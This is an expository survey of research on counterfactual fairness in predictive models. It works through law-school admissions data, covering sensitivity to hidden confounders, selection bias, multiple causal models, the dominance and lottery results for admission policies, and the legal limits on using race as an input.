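Rosenblatt and Witter also try to prove that counterfactual fairness and group ordering can conflict. They imagine two people, exactly one of whom is charming, with each equally likely to be the one. The predictor gives a good forecast to the charming person if both are short and to the other person if both are tall. Each person has a 50% chance of a good forecast at either height, so the predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness, even though changing both heights reverses the pair's order. Silva objects that the example links one person's charm to the other's, which counterfactual fairness was never meant to cover. The example also relies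 on nobody knowing who is charming. If the record showed this, changing a person's height would flip a known forecast, and the predictor would violate counterfactual fairness.

A more realistic conflict arises when unfairness affects members of the same group unequally. Dana scored 34 on the LSAT. Suppose that Sam, from the same group, scored 35, and that unequal schooling lowered Dana's score by six points and Sam's by two. Without that effect, Dana would have scored 40 and Sam 37. Preserving the recorded order keeps Sam ahead, while a predictor based on the corrected scores puts Dana first. The additive law-school model cannot make this correction, because it adds the same six points to every score in the group. To make it, an analyst would need information about each student's schooling.

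### Parity among students with equal knowledge

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* assumes that the analyst can work out a person's main latent variable, such as ability, from their record and group, and it redraws the remaining noise for the counterfactual. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of the latent variable. If that variable is also independent of group, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity overall. The reverse does not hold, because groups can have the same overall distribution of forecasts even when people of equal ability in different groups receive different forecasts.

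The two criteria can differ greatly. In an artificial example, greater ability raises a score in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that only equalises groups matches high scorers with high scorers, so it treats the most able members of one group like the least able members of the other.

The law-school data contain nothing so extreme. The paper compares black and white students and reports each result relative to an unadjusted model. The last two columns give squared distances between the groups' forecasts, so 0 means the forecasts match and 1 means no improvement over the unadjusted model.

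| How the analyst estimated knowledge | Predictor | RMSE | Gap at equal knowledge | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 equations | Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| The 2017 equations | WFR | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| The 2017 equations | The paper's method | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| A neural network | Fair K | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| A neural network | WFR | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
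| A neural network | The paper's method | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the 2017 equations, WFR reduced the gap at equal knowledge by 91% according to the paper's figures, or by about 70% if we take square roots to get back to ordinary distances, although the paper describes it as failing to reduce the gap. So equalising the groups, without estimating knowledge, achieved most of what the causal criterion required. The paper's method removed more of the gap at almost the same accuracy.

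The choice of estimate for knowledge mattered much more than the choice of method. When a neural network estimated knowledge, Fair K left 69% of the overall gap in place. A predictor that uses only knowledge should have no such gap if knowledge is independent of race, so the network's estimate must have carried information about race. WFR looked reasonably fair under one estimate but far less fair than the unadjusted model under the other.

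### When other group criteria apply

Anthis and Veitch show that the right statistical counterpart to counterfactual fairness depends on how the protected attribute became associated with the outcome, so it is not always parity. They also consider equalised odds and calibration. Equalised odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same actual outcome. Calibration requires outcomes to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same prediction.

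A counterfactually fair predictor in their setting uses only the part of a record that A does not affect. Call this part W. The question is then how W, A and the recorded outcome Y are related in the data:

- **Measurement error.** Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution but not who commits them. W is unrelated to A, so counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** Sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests, and the data cover only people who were tested. This relates W to A, but only through Y, so the match is with equalised odds.
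- **Selection on predictors.** A bank has data only on its customers, whose finances and group both affected whether they joined. W is now related to A directly, but A says nothing more about Y once W is known, so the match is with calibration.

Anthis and Veitch checked this on the Adult income data by adding an artificial protected attribute and introducing each bias in turn. The table shows the differences between groups for their counterfactually fair predictor.

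| Bias | Parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each case only the expected criterion is close to zero. The researchers built the data to fit their graphs, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not show which graph describes a real dataset.

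The matches also require that the protected attribute have no effect on the true outcome and that no causal effects cancel exactly. For law-school grades, the first condition would hold if race affected only the marking. If race also affects how much students learn, none of the three matches is guaranteed. The second condition rules out using these results to defend rescaling or rank matching, because both methods make the direct use of race cancel its effect through the scores.

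### The same forecasts for different reasons

Under the usual law-school assumptions, a predictor based on the true latent variables satisfies parity. A causal model can still change how students rank within a group, but the simplest linear version doesn't. That version mainly contributes a justification for the forecasts.

Two law schools could make identical forecasts for different reasons. The first has decided that every racial group should have the same distribution of forecasts, and the second has concluded that race lowered some students' scores without affecting their knowledge. If new research showed that half of the LSAT gap came through a causal path the second school considers fair, only that school would have reason to change its forecasts. Silva calls rules for removing unfair information "snake oil" if they make no assumptions about the real world. That is too harsh on a school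 that openly chooses parity as a policy, but it is a reasonable warning to one that presents parity as a correction for discrimination.

The distinction can also matter in law. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case in which the US Supreme Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination. The court also required evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

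## Testing the model for hidden causes, selection and rival assumptions

A law school that says race lowered some students' scores without affecting their knowledge has to defend the causal model behind that claim. Accurate forecasts do not support that model over others, because very different models can fit the same scores. An analyst can instead ask how unfair the predictor would be if a particular assumption were wrong. Researchers have done this for assumptions about hidden causes, selection into the data and the choice between rival models.

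### Hidden causes of GPA and LSAT

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start with a graph in which race affects GPA and LSAT, and GPA also affects LSAT. In what they call Model A, the error terms for GPA and LSAT are independent. Model B has the same arrows, but its errors have a correlation p, which represents hidden causes of both scores. The test measures how unfair a predictor built on Model A would be if Model B were true:

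1. Fit Model A and compute each student's two errors.
2. Train a predictor of FYA that uses only these errors, which makes it counterfactually fair under Model A.
3. Choose a value of p and fit Model B to the same students.
4. Use Model B to compute the GPA and LSAT score that each student would have had in the other racial group.
5. Put these counterfactual scores into Model A's equations, compute the errors they imply, and make a new forecast from them.
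6. Average the squared difference between each student's two forecasts.

If Model A were true, the two forecasts would match and the average would be zero. The analyst has to try many values of p because the right one cannot be determined from the data. Model B can fit the scores equally well at any p if more of the link between GPA and LSAT comes from hidden causes and less from the arrow.

This kind of test is called sensitivity analysis, and Kilbertus and colleagues trace it back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. An analyst can also start by deciding how much unfairness would be unacceptable, then find the smallest correlation that would produce it and ask an expert whether hidden causes could create a correlation that strong.

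On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from 0, climbed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose sharply again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones, which Kilbertus and colleagues regard as a peculiarity of these data. They suspect that neither steep rise is due to hidden causes. The jump near 0 may come from a slight misspecification of the model, and the rise above 0.9 from numerical instability, because the fitted weights can change rapidly when the errors are almost perfectly correlated.

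Dana's case gives a reason to doubt the middle of the curve too. With an arrow from GPA to LSAT, her equation was

LSAT = 23.8 − 4.8R + 4 × GPA + ε_L

and her errors were 0.2 for GPA and 2.2 for LSAT. Suppose that hidden causes produce the whole link between the two scores and the arrow does not exist. The right equation is then LSAT = 37 − 6R + ε_L, and in group 0 Dana would have had a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 40. Model A would give these scores an LSAT error of

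40 − 23.8 − 4 × 3.5 = 2.2

This is the error she started with, so her forecast does not change.

The same thing happens at every value of p. Hidden causes of GPA and LSAT affect how much of race's effect on LSAT passes through GPA, but not the total effect, which is what ordinary counterfactual fairness concerns. If the errors are normal and the equations can absorb the correlation, as the polynomials in this study can, the measured unfairness should always be zero. But the fitting procedure penalises large weights, and Model B needs ever larger weights as p approaches 1, so the penalty may account for much of the curve.

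Hidden causes of GPA and LSAT matter more for path-specific fairness, where Dana's corrected score depends on whether GPA affects LSAT. Kilbertus and colleagues sketch how to extend their test to such cases. Their experiments do not cover hidden causes that race shares with the scores, such as a mother's race, which affects both her child's race and the family's income. Hidden causes of this kind would be more serious because they would make the estimate of race's total effect wrong.

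Kilbertus and colleagues also trained two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without it. Both had higher unfairness scores than the fair predictor at any value of p, but the scores are not comparable because the researchers measured the ordinary predictors differently. They calculated how far each forecast was from the fair predictor's forecast for the same student, without changing anyone's race. On that measure, giving everyone the same forecast would count as unfair, although it is perfectly fair in the counterfactual sense. For a proper comparison, an analyst would need to change race under Model B for all the predictors. The ordinary ones would probably still do worse. In the earlier example, Dana's forecast from GPA and LSAT alone rose by 0.33 when her race changed, a squared difference of about 0.11.

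A second experiment used a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict their health from three measures of satisfaction. The curve had much the same shape as before, rising early, levelling off, then rising again. The two datasets were very different, so the similarity is consistent with the suspicion that the method produces part of the shape.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on how far hidden causes could distort several measures of causal fairness. They also train neural networks that limit the worst case and test the method on prison-sentencing data. An analyst who uses such a guarantee still has to decide how strong the hidden causes could be.

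### How students got into the data

The 2022 paper on selection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic examines another implication of independent errors. If the errors are independent of sex, the men in the data, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of scores as the women. Statisticians call this property ignorability. Researchers can usually rely on it only in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

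In the whole population, sex at birth is a matter of chance in much the same way. But everyone in the law-school data took the LSAT, won a place and enrolled, and sex may affect each of these steps. Some of the men might not have gone to law school if they had been women. If so, the scores of the women who did enrol are a poor guide to the scores those men would have had as women.

The same problem arises with race, as a variation on Dana's example shows. Suppose that LSAT = 37 − 6R + ε_L holds among all applicants, where ε_L has a standard deviation of 5 in each group, and that law schools enrol exactly those applicants who score at least 34. To get in, applicants need an error of at least −3 in group 0 and at least 3 in group 1.

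| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error among applicants | 0 | 0 |
| Average LSAT among applicants | 37 | 31 |
| Average error among enrolled students | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Average LSAT among enrolled students | 39.3 | 37.1 |

Race and the errors are unrelated among applicants but related among enrolled students, so an analyst who has data only on enrolled students would estimate the effect of race as 2.2 points instead of 6. Dana scored 34, which is 3 points above the average applicant in her group but 3.1 points below the average enrolled student. The analyst would calculate her counterfactual score as 36.2 instead of 40.

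Racial preferences in admissions could reduce or even reverse this distortion. If the schools accepted scores of 28 or more from group 1, applicants in both groups would need an error of at least −3, and the errors of enrolled students would again be independent of race. But this independence requires a preference exactly as large as the effect of race, and nobody can check that using only the records of people who enrolled.

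### A limit that can expose the problem

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic also derive a limit that can show when ignorability fails, and they put it at 0.753 for the law-school data. Such a limit can arise from counts of people, for example when 1,000 men and 753 women enter the data from equally large populations.

1. If sex at birth is a matter of chance, about 753 people in the male population would have ended up in the data had they been women.
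2. At most 753 of the 1,000 men in the data can therefore be people who would also have been there as women.
3. If ignorability holds within the data, these 1,000 men would, as women, have had records like those of the 753 women.
4. Suppose that women with such records have a 90% chance of entering the data. About 900 of the 1,000 men would then have entered as women, which contradicts step 2.

Ignorability therefore requires this average chance of entry to be no higher than 0.753. A higher figure would prove that the errors depend on sex among the students in the data, provided that sex is random in the wider population and the records capture what determines entry. The errors might not be independent even if the figure is lower. Estimating the chance would require records of similar women who did not enter the data, which the bar passage study does not have.

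Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that selection bias is almost always present when people apply fair machine learning. As a result, observational data alone cannot determine most of the causal effects that matter for fairness. Silva agrees that selection is extremely important and thinks the 2022 paper should have gone further, because the way people enter the data often changes between training a predictor and using it. The law-school predictor has this problem because it learns from enrolled students but would be used on applicants.

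### Parity without a causal meaning

An analyst can always fit a model with independent errors to the enrolled students, even if selection has made the groups different. One such model, the percentile version, matches students by rank within their own groups. A predictor based on it gives every group the same distribution of forecasts.

Two students with the same rank may not be each other's counterfactuals. Dana scored 34, which is the cut-off and therefore the lowest possible score among enrolled students in group 1. The percentile version would match her with the lowest scorer in group 0, who also has 34, and would therefore imply that race did not affect her score. In fact, race lowered it by six points. The predictor achieves demographic parity among the enrolled students but does not correct for the effect of race. For this reason, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic hold that when ignorability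 fails, a model of this kind offers only demographic parity.

One example is a disability that, on average, halves the time a person can work or study each day. Someone who has this disability and still earns grades and an LSAT score good enough for law school is probably exceptional and, without the disability, would have done far better than most applicants. But the model matches this person with an average applicant who has no disability, so the predictor treats them as average.

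Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise such a candidate. Let X_d be a person's score with the disability and X_n the score without it, and assume that nobody would score lower without it. Two candidates both score x, but only the first has the disability:

First candidate: X_d = x and X_n ≥ x  
Second candidate: X_n = x and X_d ≤ x

The first candidate's scores are both at least as high as the second's. A predictor that uses both scores, and never lowers its forecast when either rises, must therefore rank the first candidate at least as high as the second.

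This inequality still allows X_n and X_d to be equal, however, which is the case that worries Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. If selection hides the effect of the disability, an analyst could estimate that the two are equal for everyone. The assumption that nobody would do worse without the disability would still hold, and the two candidates would get the same forecast. Silva's argument supports the definition, but it does not correct a model fitted only to people who were selected. To correct the model, the analyst needs data on rejected applicants or outside evidence about how much the disability lowers scores.

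### Approximate fairness under several models

*When Worlds Collide*, the companion to the 2017 paper, deals with uncertainty by requiring a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. Let x_a be a person's record under group a, and let f be the predictor. If a model gives exact counterfactual records, the requirement is

|f(x_a, a) − f(x_a′, a′)| ≤ t

for every other group a′, where t is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. With t = 0.1, for example, a change of race could move a student's forecast by at most a tenth of a standard deviation of first-year grades. If the model leaves the counterfactual record partly to chance, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, given the person's actual record.

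Without a tolerance, the requirement would soon rule out every useful predictor. Suppose one expert thinks that being in group 1 lowers LSAT scores by six points, and another thinks it lowers them by four. For exact fairness under both models, someone in group 1 who scored 34 must get the same forecast as people in group 0 who scored 40 and 38. The same argument from other starting scores requires equal forecasts for 36 and 38, for 40 and 42, and so on. If a third expert says five points, every whole-number score has to get the same forecast.

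A small tolerance avoids this. Let the forecast, apart from a constant, be

b × LSAT + g × R

When R changes from 1 to 0, this forecast changes by 6b − g under the six-point model and by 4b − g under the four-point model. Setting g = 5b makes these changes b and −b. With b = 0.04, the predictor is then approximately fair under both models for any tolerance of at least 0.04. The more the experts' estimates differ, the larger the tolerance has to be or the less weight the predictor can give to LSAT.

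*When Worlds Collide* rejects the alternative of averaging predictors that are each fair under their own model. The average may be unfair under all the models. Here, averaging b × (LSAT + 6R) and b × (LSAT + 4R) gives a forecast that changes by b in both models. That change may be harmless, but averaging does not limit its size, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

The researchers train the predictor by minimising its prediction error plus a penalty. For each student and each model, the penalty is the amount by which the change in the forecast exceeds t. They then look for the smallest penalty weight that meets the requirement. Only training requires the counterfactual records, so a law school could apply the finished predictor without estimating anyone's latent variables, but the predictor would use race as an input.

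### The law-school models and the cost in accuracy

The law-school experiment includes only black and white students, and race is its only protected attribute. It uses the two models from 2017, one with additive error terms and the other with a latent variable for knowledge and a Poisson equation for LSAT.

The prediction error rose as the tolerance tightened, and a larger δ changed the balance between accuracy and fairness further. *When Worlds Collide* reports these results only in a plot, which compares them with a constant forecast and a predictor trained without the penalty. The increase in error could never look large on this scale, because even a predictor that uses every input is only slightly more accurate than a constant forecast.

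The definition applies to everyone, but in the experiment the requirement had to hold for only 95% of students under both models. Up to one student in 20 could therefore have a forecast that changes with race by more than the allowed amount. An analyst should check who these students are, since they might all come from the smaller group.

### Where the list of candidates comes from

A reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* asked how an analyst would get the list of candidate models. The researchers answered that experts or algorithms such as PC and FCI could supply it. The reviewer was not satisfied, because even an algorithm that found a single graph would not supply the equations and latent distributions that the method needs. Another reviewer wanted tests with many more models, and a third pointed out that the method cannot give more weight to the more plausible ones.

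The two candidate models in the law-school experiment have the same arrows among race, GPA, LSAT and FYA. In both, the latent variables are independent of race, and neither model includes the law school a student attends or an arrow from GPA to LSAT. A predictor that is fair under both models may be unfair if any of these shared assumptions is wrong. A more demanding list of models would include one in which race affects knowledge and one in which LSAT affects FYA through the choice of school.

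*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes how to generate graphs for auditing an existing predictor. The analyst first lists any arrows that experts consider impossible or certain. The analyst then draws random samples from the data with replacement, runs a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and keeps every graph that fits both the result and the experts' list. After fitting equations to each graph, the analyst calculates how often predictions change with the protected attribute and reports how much this frequency varies between graphs.

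In a test on artificial data, ruling out arrows into the protected attribute reduced disagreement between graphs from 0.77 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forbidding an arrow from the protected attribute to one of the other variables reduced the average variance of a random forest's scores between graphs to 0.0017, compared with 0.0277 when there were no restrictions. If an expert forbids that arrow by mistake, the audit will look more certain but be wrong. The discovery algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection, so the law-school data would violate its assumptions.

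### Bounds in place of equations

An analyst who does not trust any set of equations can still work out the range of possible answers, which is called partial identification. Suppose that 50% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 have high LSAT scores, and that race is unrelated to the latent variables. Among 100 students from group 1, 10 have high scores and 90 do not. If all 100 had been in group 0, about 50 would have had high scores. Those 50 could include anywhere from none to all of the 10 who already had high scores, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 low scorers would have moved up. A low scorer in group 1 would therefore have had a chance of between 44% and 56% of a high score in group 0, whatever the equations.

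Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, extend this idea to larger graphs with hidden causes. Their method requires every measured variable to have a finite number of values, and they show that each hidden cause can then be treated the same way without loss of generality. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough. The method draws many combinations of equations and distributions of the hidden causes that fit the data, calculates the counterfactual effect for each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The effect could still lie outside this range, because the other 5% of the combinations also fit the data.

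Researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and asked how the probability of a high-risk score would change if a woman with a given record had been a man.

| Prior offences | Current charge | Change in the probability of a high-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| More than two | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
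| More than two | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Two of the four ranges include zero, so for these women we cannot tell from the data even whether the effect is positive or negative. An analyst who assumed linear equations would have got a single number in each case and might never have noticed this uncertainty.

Bounds of this kind still depend on the graph, so widening them cannot resolve a disagreement between two graphs. Rho and colleagues, including Bareinboim, used the FCI algorithm and their own judgement to draw a graph with no path along the arrows from race to the COMPAS score. In this graph, race has exactly zero effect on the score, so they conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. They attribute the gap of about 25 percentage points between African American defendants and others to hidden causes that race shares with other variables. In an earlier paper,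 Plecko and Bareinboim had drawn race as a cause of the score, both directly and through criminal records.

Fairness measures that do not use a causal model have the same problem. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested the most common measures of parity between groups on 14 standard datasets with three kinds of classifier. They allowed for selection, outcomes recorded by a flawed proxy and other faults in the data, and found that even minor faults could make an assessment of fairness uninformative.

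### What an analyst should report

A reader can judge a claim of counterfactual fairness only if the analyst states which people it covers. For the law-school data, the analyst must say whether the equations describe applicants or enrolled students, and what the analysis assumes about admissions. If the claim is about applicants, the analyst should show how the result changes under a stricter admission rule and under a larger racial preference.

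For hidden causes, the report should give the range of correlations tried, the reason for choosing that range, and the largest change in a student's forecast. It should use the same measure for the fair predictor and for the ordinary predictors it is meant to improve on. It should also give the worst cases and the groups they come from, because an average can hide a few large changes.

The report should list the rival models, name the people or algorithms that proposed each one, and give the reasons for rejecting others. It should feature the assumptions that all the models share most prominently, because agreement between the models doesn't test them. Where the analyst can give only a range, the report should say so, even if the range includes zero.

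For Dana, the analyst would report a counterfactual LSAT score of 40 from the equation for applicants, 36.2 from the additive equation for enrolled students and 34 from matching percentiles among enrolled students. At 0.04 of FYA per LSAT point, the choice of model could change the FYA forecast by up to 0.24. The analyst would add that all three scores depend on the assumption that race has no effect on knowledge.

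## Using the predictions in admission decisions

Whether a change of 0.24 in Dana's forecast matters depends on how the law school uses the forecast. The forecast covers only Dana's own first-year grades, but places are limited, so whether she gets an offer also depends on the other applicants. With a forecast of 0.20, she is admitted if the cut-off is 0.15 but rejected if stronger competition raises it to 0.25.

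If a predictor is exactly counterfactually fair, admitting everyone above a fixed cut-off is also counterfactually fair. But an approximately fair predictor may not lead to approximately fair decisions. If changing an applicant's race can move the forecast by up to 0.1, that shift makes little difference to most applicants, but it could decide the outcome for anyone within 0.1 of the cut-off.

Silva wants schools to separate prediction from admission decisions, and admits that the abstract of the 2017 paper blurred the two. The predictor should forecast first-year grades, and the school should then allocate offers by a fixed rule not learned from data. He warns against training a predictor on past offers because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have succeeded, and because a school that believes its past decisions were biased has little reason to imitate them.

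### What a school might want

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, apply causal definitions of fairness directly to decisions and ask what they cost. In their main example, a college values both graduation and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant is

chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

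The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education, and λ is zero or more. With λ = 0.25, belonging to this group counts the same as an extra 25 percentage points in the chance of graduating.

People can disagree about λ. The results also cover other preferences, provided that everyone agrees on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. One policy strongly dominates another if it admits no more applicants than there are places and everyone with such preferences prefers it.

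A policy can avoid being dominated only if it uses a cut-off for each group. If a policy rejects one applicant and admits a less promising one from the same group, the college can swap them. The swap keeps the number of students from each group the same and raises the expected number of graduates, so everyone prefers it.

### Why most fair policies lose

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider four kinds of causal fairness:

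| Definition | Requirement for admissions |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across groups among those who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates among similar applicants whose outcomes would be the same if admitted and the same if rejected |
| Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness | Changing race along the unfair routes does not change the chance of admission |
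| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share of each group would have graduated if admitted |

They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies one of the first three definitions has an alternative that strongly dominates it. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a randomly drawn decimal that equals exactly 0.5.

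Counterfactual equalised odds shows why. Only policies with a cut-off for each group can avoid being dominated. Once the college chooses a cut-off for one group, only one cut-off for the other group admits the same share of future graduates. The number of places then determines both cut-offs. But they must also admit equal shares of the applicants who would not graduate, and the college has nothing left to adjust. These shares could be equal by coincidence, but a slight change in the distribution would make them unequal.

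Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and some policies that satisfy it are not dominated. But Nilforoshan and colleagues show that every policy that satisfies it is dominated in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in each group follow a beta distribution (a flexible type of distribution for numbers between 0 and 1).

### How counterfactual fairness becomes a lottery

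Counterfactual fairness can lead to a much starker result. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and that any applicant could have had any score if they had belonged to the other group.

1. Find the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 70%.
2. Under counterfactual fairness, this applicant's chance must also average 70% over the scores they might have had in the other group.
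3. Nobody's chance exceeds 70%, so the average can reach 70% only if everyone in the other group has a 70% chance.
4. Apply the same argument from the other group back to the first. Everyone now has the same chance, whatever their score.

The college must therefore hold a lottery. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could base the chance of admission on age but still not on test scores.

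An invented example shows what a college gives up by using a lottery. The college has 900 applicants for 450 places. The target group has 100 high scorers and 200 low scorers, and the other group has 400 high scorers and 200 low scorers. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would graduate.

| Policy | Students from the target group | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 150 | 280 |
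| All 100 high scorers and 60 low scorers from the target group, and 290 high scorers from the other | 160 | 336 |
| 450 high scorers chosen at random, regardless of group | 90 | 360 |

The second policy beats the lottery on both counts, so everyone prefers it whatever their λ.

### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places, with a third of the applicants in the target group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only race and the score. Under their equations, applicants in the target group have an average test score of 51 and an average chance of graduating, if admitted, of 50%. For the other applicants, these averages are 60 and about 68%.

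With λ set to 0.25, the best policy under each fairness definition produces fewer graduates and fewer students from the target group than some other policy would. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy is a lottery that gives each applicant a 50% chance of admission, which would admit about 16,700 students from the target group. The best policy is also a lottery when the only path considered unfair runs from race through education and the test score to the decision.

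The example uses the number of admitted students who graduate, some of whom would have graduated elsewhere. In the simulation, an applicant with a preparation score of 0 has a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected. For an applicant with a score of 3, the chances are 95% and 92%. The college's stated preferences favour the second applicant, although admission increases the first applicant's chance of graduating much more. A college could value that increase instead, and the theorem would cover that preference too.

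The theorem does not apply to anyone who values counterfactual fairness for its own sake and would tolerate fewer graduates to get it. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include preferences about diversity in the value of each decision and choose the policy with the best expected results. This approach also requires causal knowledge, because the college has to estimate how admission affects each applicant.

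### The law-school model as an exception

The lottery result does not apply if race shifts every score by the same amount, as it does in the additive law-school model. If being in group 1 lowers every LSAT score by six points, a school can admit group 0 applicants who score at least 40 and group 1 applicants who score at least 34. Changing an applicant's race would then never change the decision.

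The dominance theorem does not apply either, because it assumes that an applicant's value to the school in one group does not determine their value in the other. In the earlier comparison, forecasts from the model with every feature averaged −0.9 for Dana's group and 0.1 for the other group. Ranking applicants by the level 3 forecast gives the same order as adding 1.0 to the full forecast of everyone in Dana's group and then ranking. A school that valued first-year grades and had chosen λ = 1.0 would pick this ranking, so no other policy dominates it. But here λ comes from the causal model, and the school may have wanted a different value.

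This exception depends on assuming that a student's two potential scores have a correlation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5, Dana could have had almost any score in group 0, and the argument for a lottery applies again. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare in practice, because the effect of race on scores probably varies from person to person.

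Using knowledge (K) as the input does not avoid the problem. K does not change with race, but the school has to estimate it from race and scores. If Dana's luck on the test would have been different in group 0, her estimated K would have been too.

### Silva's defence of the definition

Silva regards counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that goes into a prediction. The definition does not specify how to measure error, what else to consider or how to allocate places. A school could, for example, rank applicants by fair predictions and also reserve a minimum number of places for students from a particular background. He thinks anyone who expects the definition alone to determine who gets a place has seriously misunderstood it.

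This is a good defence of the predictor, but the school still faces the trade-off. If it admits everyone whose fair forecast is above a single cut-off, its decisions are counterfactually fair, but the drawback that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe may apply. If it sets aside places by race, an applicant's race can change the decision even though the forecast stays the same.

### Admission when obstacles remain

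If Dana still faces obstacles in law school, her grades may be closer to the full model's forecast of −0.70 than to the level 3 forecast of 0.20, and admission may not benefit her. Silva takes this criticism more seriously than the technical ones. He accepts that such a student might do better on a less demanding course, which is also the concern behind the disputed mismatch hypothesis.

He suggests using both forecasts. The school would first reject applicants whose ordinary forecasts are extremely poor, then rank the rest by their fair forecasts. With a first cut-off of −1.0, Dana would reach the second stage and be ranked by her fair forecast of 0.20. But the first stage is not counterfactually fair. An applicant from her group with an ordinary forecast of −1.1 would be rejected, though the same person would have had a forecast of about −0.1 in the other group and passed.

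Silva's larger point is that students need not bear most of the loss if they fail. An admissions officer who rejects disadvantaged applicants to save them from wasting time and money assumes that they must. Governments or charities could cover some of the cost, and universities could make it easy for struggling students to transfer to a course that suits them better. For business loans, he suggests tax incentives that would encourage banks to share the risk. These measures would reduce the loss from failure, though they would not make the student more likely to succeed on the original course.

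### Lookahead counterfactual fairness

Students may also change their behaviour in response to a predictor. Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore apply the fairness requirement to a person's later outcome Y′ instead of the prediction. For every possible outcome y and every other group a′, they require

P(Y′(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

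In their law-school experiment, students respond by changing their knowledge:

K′ = K + η × (increase in the forecast per unit of K)

The number η represents how much effort students can make. The more the predictor rewards knowledge, the more they learn.

An ordinary counterfactually fair predictor cannot close an existing gap under this rule. Suppose FYA = wK + sA, so belonging to group 1 changes a student's grade by s. A fair predictor rewards K equally whichever group the student is in, so K rises by the same amount either way and the gap remains s.

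Zuo and colleagues give a stronger incentive to students who would have had better grades in the other group. They do this by adding a term p × Y̌² to the forecast, where Y̌ is the student's counterfactual grade. After students respond, the gap is

s × (1 − 2pηw²)

Setting p = 1/(2ηw²) removes the gap, and setting p to half that value halves it. The resulting predictor is not counterfactually fair in the original sense, because Y̌ depends on the student's group.

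The experiment uses 21,791 law students, the 2017 equations for knowledge and sex as the protected attribute.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Average gap in later grades | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0% |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 | 0% |
| Lookahead, half strength | 0.493 | 0.013 | 50% |
| Lookahead, full strength | 0.529 | 0.000 | 100% |

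The reductions of 50% and 100% follow directly from the formula, so they are not evidence that real students would respond this way. The data contain no record of anyone reacting to a predictor. The original gap between the sexes was tiny, and the errors of the three fair predictors differ by less than their reported margins of about 0.05. All the errors are far below those reported in 2017, when the best predictor had a mean squared error of about 0.76, so the grades may be on a different scale.

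The response rule also requires that students can raise K by working harder and that raising it improves their law-school grades. A tutor who teaches only test technique could raise students' LSAT scores and forecasts without improving their later grades.

### Race as an input under US law

A school needs Dana's race to compute her fair forecast. With weights of 0.3 per grade point and 0.04 per LSAT point, her forecast is 0.33 higher than that of an applicant from group 0 whose record differs from hers only in race.

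In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. *Civil Rights in Reverse*, published by Georgetown Law, describes the ruling as functionally barring admissions decisions based on an interest in diversity. Before the ruling, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". Courts in earlier higher-education cases had already ruled against formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, and Dana's extra 0.33 looks very much like such a weight.

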